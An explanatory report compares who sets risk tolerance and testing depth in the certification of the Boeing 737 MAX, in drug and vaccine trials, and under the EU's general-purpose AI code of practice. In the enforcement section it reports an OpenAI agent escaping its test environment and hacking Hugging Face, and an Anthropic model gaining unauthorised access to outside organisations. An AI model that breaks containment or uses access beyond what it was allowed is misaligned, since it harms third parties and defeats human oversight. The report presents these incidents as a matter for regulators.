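*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the certification complied with the rules. The staff argued that if an aircraft could comply and still crash twice, the rules themselves were flawed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) team was less sure that the MAX had complied, and asked the FAA to check it again against three regulations.

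The rules set a very strict limit on the probability of "catastrophic" failures, those that could destroy an aircraft. But Boeing rated MCAS "major" for normal flight, which made the limit 10,000 times looser. If the FAA had tightened the catastrophic limit to one in a trillion, MCAS would not have changed. Experts and the regulator had set the risk tolerance, but Boeing's rating determined whether deeper analysis was required, so Boeing also largely controlled how thoroughly MCAS was analyzed. An AI company that chooses its own model's risk tier has the same power.

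A better safeguard would have been a check of the rating by someone outside Boeing, repeated when Boeing made MCAS four times as powerful. The JATR team believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Some of its members recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard that depends mainly on the crew's reaction, to see whether it could be catastrophic. That would catch cases like MCAS only if the FAA also used realistic reaction times.

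### The case for delegation

Regulators delegate because they don't have enough people or knowledge to do the work themselves, and because the engineers who designed a system usually understand it best. Most aviation authorities delegate. The JATR team did not consider extensive delegation unsafe as long as the regulator stayed closely involved.

The safety record also counts in favour of delegation. Flying became far safer over decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff. By 2019 the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and accidents on American airlines had killed one passenger in more than 10 years. Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed, so the record can't show how much delegation helped, but it does make it hard to argue that delegation is bound to fail.

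A shortage of expertise also makes delegation harder to supervise. The FAA's Boeing office had two technical staff for each family of airliner, and some were new engineers with little certification experience. Boeing's delegated engineers showed signs of undue pressure, and company procedures made it difficult for them to take concerns directly to the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the five main factors the House investigators identified, as Boeing tried to keep up with the new Airbus A320neo.

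### What changed after the crashes

The FAA had independent experts evaluate the redesign of MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The new version compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA the details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. The requirement, which would have covered MCAS, applies even if the FAA has delegated the certification work, and whatever hazard rating the manufacturer has proposed for the system.

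The act also requires the FAA to review and validate the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates work on a critical design feature. But the act defines a critical feature as one whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, so a system mistakenly rated "major" might still avoid this check. The duty to disclose gives the FAA a chance to notice the mistake, if it has staff who can recognise it.

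The act also addresses pressure on the manufacturer's employees. The FAA must approve each person who acts on its behalf in certifying airliners, and managers face penalties for interfering with their work. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but could still punish these employees through pay and layoffs.

The FAA took longer to update the severity scale. Specialists had recommended changes in 2001, but the FAA's official guidance still dated from 1988 when Boeing developed the MAX, and it had no separate hazardous class. The FAA proposed a new rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2022) and adopted it in 2024, 23 years after the recommendations.

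The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it returned part of that power, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

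## How large a drug trial must be

Aviation regulators rely on analysis of what might fail because no aircraft maker can fly a prototype for a billion hours. But a drug company can give its product to people and count how many it harms, so how thoroughly a drug has been tested depends largely on how many people took it and for how long.

### Who sets the numbers

American drug companies once chose their own tests. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts how Congress responded. From 1938 companies had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new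 drug was safe, but the agency had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and gave the FDA the power to demand clinical trials.

The company, called the sponsor, still designs its trials and proposes how many people to enrol. It must agree with the FDA beforehand on the endpoints, which are the outcomes the trial will measure, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). The FDA can inspect the company's data and refuse approval if the evidence is insufficient. About half of the FDA's 2023 budget of roughly $8 billion came from fees paid by the companies it oversees. The fees are mandatory, so a company can't stop paying because it dislikes a decision.

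A body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) publishes guidelines for sponsors and regulators on what evidence a drug needs. According to FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a group of experts drafted E1, the guideline on trial size, and consulted the regulators. E1 covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening.

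### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes some serious harm in a proportion p of the people who take it. Each person then has a chance of 1 − p of escaping it. If n people take the drug and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean trial is the one that would produce a clean trial only 5% of the time:

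(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n people have taken a drug without suffering a particular harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of that harm is below about 3/n. For small trials, it is better to use the exact 95% limit, which Carter and Woolson (2004) give in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 10 patients, the exact limit is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%. Either way, 10 patients without harm is very little evidence of safety, and Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on that basis.

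The rule also shows how expensive reassurance becomes. Ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many people.

### What 1,500 people can't show

*ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) published copy of E1, asks for three overlapping groups of people. The rule of three gives the strongest safety claim each group could support.

| Group | Highest rate of harm still plausible if nobody suffers it |
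|---|---|
| About 1,500 people in all, including those treated briefly | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 people treated for six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 people treated for a year | About 1 in 33 |

The guideline gives the last figure as 3%. It also states that trials of this size are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

If 1,500 people take a drug that harms 1 patient in 10,000, there is an 86% chance (0.9999^1,500) that none of them will be harmed. If two million people then took the drug, it would harm about 200 of them. Harms that take years to develop are even harder to catch, because the guideline doesn't require anyone to take the drug for longer than 12 months before approval. Even when a rare illness appears in a trial, one or two cases may be impossible to tell from cases that would have occurred without the drug.

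These numbers are partly a compromise with what companies can manage. The guideline describes the choice of 100 people for a year as "to a large extent a judgement", based on the chance of detecting a harm and on practical considerations. At the time, Japan was accepting as few as 500 patients in total because it relied more on monitoring after approval. In answering a statistical question, experts had also decided how much undetected risk the public should bear, which is a question of values.

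They did specify when the usual numbers wouldn't apply. A sponsor needs more people if animal studies or similar drugs suggest a particular danger, or if the drug offers only a small benefit. It may need fewer if few patients will use the drug.

The guideline, E1, doesn't seem to have changed since 1995. The British government's list of ICH guidelines, *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*, marks revised guidelines with an R and a number, and E1 has no such mark.

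### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s it killed about 600,000 of them a year worldwide. In the United States it killed only 20 to 40 a year but sent about 50,000 to hospital. In August 1998 the United States licensed the first rotavirus vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield. In trials it had prevented almost all hospital admissions for the disease.

In the trials, five of the 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. So did one of the 4,633 infants in the comparison group. These rates, about 5 and 2 per 10,000, could easily differ by chance. Wyeth listed the condition on the package insert as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring.

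By July 1999 doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception among vaccinated infants. Eight of the babies needed surgery, and all of them recovered. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), shows how little evidence the agency had. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, so chance alone would have produced 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose. But the CDC knew that people report only some of the cases that occur. Early figures from Minnesota and from a Californian health insurer also pointed to a higher risk, although neither was conclusive. The CDC recommended postponing vaccination, since the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and waiting would do little harm.

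A national study then found that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher between 3 and 14 days after the first dose. Overall, the vaccine caused roughly one case per 10,000 infants. In October 1999 Wyeth withdrew it, and the advisers dropped their recommendation.

RotaShield's trials had almost no chance of establishing this. Among the 10,054 vaccinated infants, an added risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one extra case. Even if no infant had developed intussusception, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would have been about 1 in 3,350, by the rule of three.

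Whether the vaccine should have been withdrawn is a separate question. If all of the roughly 4 million babies born in the United States each year had received RotaShield, it would have caused around 400 extra bowel obstructions and prevented most of the 50,000 hospital admissions for rotavirus. By that count it would have done much more good than harm, even in a rich country. But people tend to judge an injury that a doctor causes to a healthy baby more harshly than one caused by a virus, and other vaccines were already in development.

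The balance of benefit and risk was far more favourable in countries where rotavirus killed many children. American advisers had weighed the risks for American babies, and CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledged that their decision might not suit those countries. According to Yen, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, some developing countries were reluctant to test a vaccine that had left the American market, and the studies that many experts wanted never took place. The decision therefore kept the vaccine from children in those countries as well.

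### Why the next trials needed 60,000 infants

The FDA required large trials of the next two vaccines, Merck's RotaTeq and GSK's Rotarix, to check specifically for intussusception. The rule of three gives a rough estimate of the size needed. To rule out a harm that affects 1 infant in 10,000, a company must vaccinate 30,000 infants without seeing a case. An equal number on placebo brings the total to 60,000.

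The real problem was harder, because some babies develop intussusception without any vaccine. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, an account of the RotaTeq trial whose authors include Merck scientists, set out the calculation. They assumed 50 natural cases per 100,000 infants a year and counted 102 days of risk for each infant across three doses. That works out as

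60,000 × (50/100,000) × (102/365) ≈ 8 cases

or about four in each half of the trial. A vaccine as risky as RotaShield would add three more among the 30,000 vaccinated infants, making seven against four. If a harmless vaccine and a placebo produced 11 cases between them, chance would give the vaccine group seven or more in about 27% of trials. Sixty thousand infants were too few to detect one extra case in 10,000 if those cases were spread evenly over the 102 days.

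Merck's solution relied on what doctors had learned about the timing of cases. Most of RotaShield's extra cases came soon after a dose, when natural cases are few, so a handful of extra cases would stand out. For each confirmed case, an independent monitoring board learned whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo, then plotted the case on a chart. Merck had drawn two lines on the chart in advance, one for the first week after a dose and one for the first six weeks. If the vaccine cases crossed either line, the board could recommend stopping the trial.

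To pass at the end of the trial, Merck also had to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine did not multiply the risk by more than 10. With so few cases, even a small excess in the vaccine group could mean failing. If there were eight cases, for example, no more than four could be in that group. If the result wasn't clear after 60,000 infants, Merck would enrol 10,000 more at a time, up to a total of 100,000.

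Merck simulated the trial thousands of times before running it. A harmless vaccine passed in 94% of the simulations. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk crossed a safety limit in 85% to 91% of them, depending on which RotaShield study the risk figures came from.

Several groups shared the decisions about RotaTeq:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The FDA, which required a large trial because of RotaShield |
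| Risk tolerance | Merck proposed the limits, and the FDA's outside advisers approved them unanimously in May 2000 |
| Testing depth | Merck designed the trial, and the FDA asked for detailed safety data on 5,000 to 10,000 of the infants |
| Judgement | The monitoring board during the trial, then the FDA |
| Release decision | The FDA |

The trial took four years at more than 500 sites in 11 countries, and its staff lost track of fewer than 1 infant in 1,000. They had to enroll one additional group of 10,000 infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases within 42 days of a dose among 34,035 vaccinated infants, and five among 34,003 on placebo. In GSK's trial of Rotarix, which had 63,225 infants, there were six cases in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group within 31 days of a dose.

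Neither result showed that the vaccines were free of risk. For RotaTeq, the plausible range was from less than half to 6.4 times the normal risk. Regulators therefore asked for further studies after approval, which found a small risk from both vaccines. Yen and colleagues estimated about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants, which would have meant at most two extra cases in Merck's trial. Even if intussusception never occurred naturally, a trial would have to vaccinate 300,000 infants without a single case to rule out a harm to 1 in 100,000.

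By then health authorities could weigh that risk against benefits they had measured. Yen and colleagues report that vaccinating babies born in one year in Mexico with Rotarix would prevent about 11,500 hospital admissions and 663 deaths by the age of five, while causing 41 admissions and two deaths.

### Healthy babies and cancer patients

Most new vaccines go through trials with 5,000 to 10,000 people, and no regulator would ask for 60,000 before approving a cancer drug. Suppose a cancer drug extends the lives of 20 patients in every 100 and kills none of the 300 people who take it in trials. It might still kill up to 1 patient in 100. Even at that rate it would help 20 people for each one it killed, and patients who might die during a four-year trial would lose a great deal by waiting for a more precise estimate of the risk.

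If a rotavirus vaccine caused intussusception in 1 baby in 100, it would put almost as many babies in hospital as it kept out, because rotavirus hospitalized roughly 1 American child in 80. A trial that can't exclude a risk of 1 in 100 is therefore nearly useless for deciding whether to vaccinate. This is why E1 says a preventive treatment for healthy people may need a larger trial, because everyone who takes it bears the risk but only a fraction will ever benefit.

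The right size also depends on how many people will use the product and how much risk they would accept, which researchers can learn by asking them. The E1 experts made a rough allowance for benefit and for small groups of patients but gave no formula for either.

### Two months in 2020

The FDA's power to demand evidence came under political pressure in the autumn of 2020, when several companies were close to having results for COVID-19 vaccines. The agency was prepared to authorise a vaccine for emergency use before full approval, but it wanted the companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months or more after their last dose. President Trump had repeatedly said that a vaccine could be ready before the election on 3 November, which the two-month standard made very unlikely.

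Peter Marks, head of the FDA's vaccine division, explained the choice of a two-month median follow-up in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020). The reactions that worried the agency most, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, tend to appear within six weeks to two months. The FDA also normally wanted safety data on at least 3,000 people, and the two-month median made it very likely that at least that many would have passed this period.

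By the rule of three, a trial in which none of 3,000 people has a reaction can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. If 15,000 people received a vaccine and half of them had been followed for two months, finding no reactions among those 7,500 would rule out a rate above 1 in 2,500. Reactions that affect 1 person in 100,000 would still be too rare to detect, and Marks said that monitoring would have to continue after authorisation.

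The White House held up the guidance during its review. On 5 October a senior official confirmed to the Associated Press that the White House had blocked publication because it saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement (WHYY, *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House*). Two other officials denied that anyone had blocked the guidance and said it had simply gone through review (GBH, 2020).

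The FDA got around the White House's block on the morning of 6 October by putting five pages of its advice to vaccine makers, including the two-month standard, into the public briefing papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. Hours later it published the full guidance, which surprised observers, according to *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (Mezher, 2020). The White House budget office had abruptly cleared it, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. That evening Trump called the new rules "just another political hit job" on Twitter, AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) reported.

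The dispute may have made little difference to the companies, which had known for weeks what the FDA wanted. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, said he couldn't imagine a company challenging the FDA, because companies needed its endorsement to persuade the public that their vaccines were safe. They therefore had a commercial reason to accept the stricter standard. Two months was also easy to understand, so any attempt to shorten it would have been obvious. Marks admitted that the number was partly a choice. He called it "right in the middle" between aggressive and conservative, and said seven weeks would also have been acceptable.

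### An FDA for AI

Many people have proposed a similar system for AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that his first priority would be a safety review like the FDA's before a model is widely released. That year, 43 submissions to a US government consultation on AI cited the FDA as an inspiration, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

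The institute compared large AI models with the riskiest class of medical devices. It concluded that the models were at least as complex and could pose risks just as severe. It recommended requiring developers to prove to a regulator that their models are safe before selling them, with third-party audits.

*Certified Safe* describes how approval might work, borrowing mostly from aviation. A developer would need permission to train any model using more than a set, large amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator would check the results and issue a document stating how the developer could release the model. Two of the main obstacles that *Certified Safe* identifies are writing a complete list of requirements and inventing experiments that reliably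 test them.

Merck's trial of RotaTeq worked because the vaccine did not change, its use was defined, and there was a specific harm to count. Infants received the final formulation in three doses, starting between 6 and 12 weeks of age. Doctors could confirm cases of intussusception with a scan or during surgery.

A frontier model has none of these advantages. The developer can update it after the tests, and users can connect it to new tools or, if they have a copy, retrain it. People use the same model to write poems, run businesses and look for flaws in software. As the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, the FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts, so its methods may miss a general model's unexpected abilities. Testers also can't count catastrophes in a trial, so they have to measure something else, such as how well a model answers questions about pathogens, and then debate what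 the score implies.

The rule of three also fits AI less well than medicine, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Nobody tries to make a vaccine harm a baby's bowel, but a criminal will keep rewording a request until the model complies, and can then share the wording with others. Even if a model refuses 30,000 ordinary dangerous requests in testing, an attacker may still succeed more than once in 10,000 tries.

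One answer is to regulate uses instead of models. AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, argued that the FDA's approach suits finished applications best and faces "potentially intractable challenges" with the underlying models. A regulator could run something like a drug trial on an AI system that reads X-rays, with real patients and an agreed error rate. But someone who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon won't submit that use for approval, so the most serious risks would escape this kind of review.

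Other critics object to giving the government a veto. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech looks like prior restraint, in which the government stops people from speaking before they have said anything. American courts rarely allow that. It argues instead for voluntary testing with government support. This objection applies more to government control over release than to deep testing, and a law could require a certain depth of testing without letting an official block the model. If testing were voluntary, developers would decide how deeply to test.

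Some parts of the drug system would work for AI models even without a good endpoint. Before Merck enrolled the first infant, it had to state what result would count as failure, and outsiders approved the limit. Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 had no published pass mark. A regulator could require a published pass mark without knowing exactly where it should be, and could forbid the developer to change it once testing begins.

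Human-uplift studies could also use the methods of drug trials directly, since they have a control group and a task that people either complete or don't. They would have to be much larger for researchers to learn anything about rare successes. Suppose 16 people, the number in each of Anthropic's two scenarios, try to plan an attack with a model's help and all fail. By the exact formula, the true success rate among such people could still be as high as 17%.

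Monitoring after release is harder to copy for AI models. It worked for RotaShield because the injuries were treatable, appeared within days, and came one at a time, so 15 reports were enough to stop vaccination before most American babies had received a dose. With an AI model, the first sign of a serious failure might be an epidemic. Wyeth could also stop shipping the vaccine, whereas a developer can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

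## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

A developer can release a frontier model in the European Union without anyone's approval, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States. But the AI Act requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced abilities. If the developer does this badly, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine it or order the model off the market.

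The Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 that explains how to comply. The European Commission (2025), in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a voluntary tool. Developers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and the rest must show it some other way. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It divides the five decisions about testing as follows:

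| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Trigger | EU lawmakers decide which models the rules cover, and the developer decides when to test during training |
| Risk tolerance | The developer |
| Testing depth | The developer, within standards that independent experts wrote |
| Judgement | The developer, though the Commission's AI Office can challenge it |
| Release decision | The developer, though the Commission can restrict or recall the model |

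### Who wrote the standards

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the chapter. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names the three chairs as Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, who worked with six vice-chairs. Bengio is one of the best-known AI researchers, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. They had nine months and wrote several drafts. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, more than 1,000 participants commented on the code as a whole, including developers, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and campaign groups.

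In a statement published with the final text, the chairs wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the safety and security chapter. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to narrow the criteria so that the rules would still cover only frontier models. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy of the statement and the final text as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

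### What the developer decides

Each developer that signs must write a safety framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The manipulation requirement may explain why OpenAI resumed tracking that risk.

For each of these risks, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached. The developer must also explain why a model that stays within its limits poses an acceptable risk, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability or someone gets around its safeguards.

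The chapter doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A developer must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but can express this in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Two developers could set quite different limits on help with biological weapons and both comply with the code if they justified their choices, whereas aviation has one limit for every manufacturer.

The developer also chooses when to run lighter tests during training, for instance after a set period or amount of computing. The code covers a company's own use of its models too, and the developer may proceed with that use only if it has found the risk acceptable. But the first firm deadline for completing a full assessment is when the model goes on the market, and by then staff may have been using it for months.

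By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report. The report must contain the developer's argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, the test results, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must also explain in the report how it decided to release the model. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter one without delay.

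### Twenty business days

Appendix 3.4 of the chapter, which covers testers' resources, requires that they have enough time to design, debug and run their tests and to analyse the results. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. The figure is therefore a benchmark rather than a legal minimum, and a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less time or that a new one needs more.

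The appendix is more specific than most company policies about the other parts of testing depth:

- **People.** Suitable testers might have a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, have designed a published and respected test, or have worked in the field for three years.
- **Access.** Testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and internal workings.
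- **Computing and staff.** Testers need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

Developers must also match the elicitation skills of the attackers they worry about. If a criminal group could retrain a stolen model and build tools for it, the testers should be able to do the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checked what eight companies had published about their models against this standard. It looked for techniques such as giving a model more computing time on hacking tasks or five attempts at a question.

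The chapter covers the number of trials in much less detail. It lists "large enough sample sizes" as one possible sign of a valid test but gives no figure. A developer could call either 300 or 30,000 trials large enough, because the right number depends on the failure rate it will accept.

The code instead relies on the phrase "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice. The advantage over a fixed list of tests is that if one company or university invents a better way to draw out a model's abilities, every signatory should have to match it, without an amendment to the code. But the AI Office must know the field well enough to recognise when a developer's methods have fallen behind.

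### External evaluators and the two exceptions

Appendix 3.5 requires developers to run their own tests and also bring in qualified external evaluators. An evaluator counts as independent only if it doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The developer must give these evaluators adequate time and access, and must not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

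Specialists widely supported this idea before the code existed. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would effectively reduce that risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible.

A developer can do without external evaluators in two situations. One is when it searched for them early, for example through an open call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk, and explain itself to the AI Office. This exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a developer for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office would need to look at the terms as well as the length of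 the search.

The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a reference model, which has usually been through a full assessment already. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer can't foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
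3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

Take two hypothetical models from the same developer, with test scores out of 100:

| | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Fully assessed six months ago | A smaller, cheaper version | The reference model with extra training in programming |
| General ability | 70 | 66 | 70 |
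| Biology | 55 | 51 | 55 |
| Hacking | 40 | 38 | 58 |
| External evaluators | Required | Not required | Required at least for cyberattacks |

Model A qualifies if its safeguards are as good as the reference model's and people will use it in much the same way. If the developer let Model A control users' computers unsupervised for hours, that might create a new way to cause harm, and the model could lose the exemption despite its low scores. Model B fails on hacking, but the comparison is separate for each risk, so the developer might still be able to skip an external evaluation of its biology skills.

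The developer of an exempt model must still assess the model's risks and send the AI Office a report justifying the exemption. It doesn't have to arrange external evaluation before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the report.

The exemption makes sense for models like A, since evaluators are scarce and spending a month retesting a weaker model would keep them from testing a stronger one. Its main weakness is that the developer makes the comparison, and could miss a dangerous improvement if its quick tests don't measure the right skill. The reference model may not have had a full assessment either, because the code also accepts models released before July 2025 if there is no good reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

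### How the number of people counts

The chapter treats a model's reach as part of its risk. According to Appendix 1, one characteristic of a systemic risk is that it grows as the model reaches more people, and the number of business users and end-users is one possible source of risk. The chapter's opening principles call for closer scrutiny of greater risks.

The code has no formula linking these factors to testing depth. Suppose two models each seriously harm one user in a million. A model with a million users would harm one person, while a model with 500 million would harm 500. The developer of the second model should take its reach into account, but the code doesn't require any particular increase in the number of trials, and the 20-day benchmark is the same for both models.

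Counting users also leaves out everyone else a model could harm. If one user could start an epidemic, a model with a few thousand users could endanger as many people as one with 500 million. The chapter addresses this separately by telling developers to consider how many people might misuse a model and how vulnerable their targets are.

The people affected have little say. Developers may use surveys, interviews with ordinary people or community consultations to learn about a model's effects, but these are optional, and the listed options also include web searches. The chapter doesn't require developers to ask anyone how much risk they would accept.

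### Who signed, and how much time testers got

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but the AI Act still applies to their models in Europe.

Signing the code has not guaranteed outside evaluators its benchmark of 20 business days with a model. METR had only 10 with each of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, even though the Commission could enforce the rules by then.

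Anthropic may still have complied with the code. The benchmark allows for exceptions, Anthropic's own teams may have had longer, and METR's work on Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from the company, which takes less time to review than new tests take to build. The Model Report should explain what access and resources the evaluators got. But developers only have to publish summaries of these reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never see the explanation.

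The AI Office has started to define what a good external evaluator is. In July 2026, it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has also scheduled a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves open how long they should stay, what they should see and when a company could redact their findings. The same issues limited METR's work at Anthropic.

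### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over new models on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act, on high-risk uses of AI, to 2027 and 2028, but it left the rules for general-purpose models in place, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

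The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint someone to do it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received requests. Cornelißen reports that most of them had not already been talking to the AI Office informally. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

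Two incidents that summer presented a harder case. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

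The Commission confirmed the requests in November. It had asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Some of the questions came from a panel of independent scientists appointed in June to help enforce the Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

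The Act may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers argue that its exemption for research puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But if the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to enforce the code during that development, and an AI company's most dangerous experiments could get the least oversight.

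### Can the AI Office reject a developer's limits?

The main objection to the code is that developers still set their own risk tolerance. They can also change it. A company doesn't need permission to revise its framework, but it must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Anthropic redefined its higher biology threshold two weeks before releasing Claude Mythos 5, and under the code it could do so again as long as it explained the change.

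Defenders of the code can reply that the developer doesn't make the final decision. The developer has to write down measurable tiers, so it can't just look at the results and declare them acceptable. If the AI Office finds the justification weak, it can question the company, test the model and, through the Commission, order changes. Before ordering changes, the Commission would normally hold a formal dialogue with the developer, in which the company could offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The risk of a large fine also gives the developer good reason to choose limits it can defend.

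The code constrains developers more than any of the companies' own policies do, but it gives the AI Office little time to act before a release. A developer adopting its first framework must approve it at least two weeks before release, so the AI Office should see the framework's limits about a week ahead. The test results may not arrive until release day. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the code doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation. A later recall would work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not for one that people had already downloaded.

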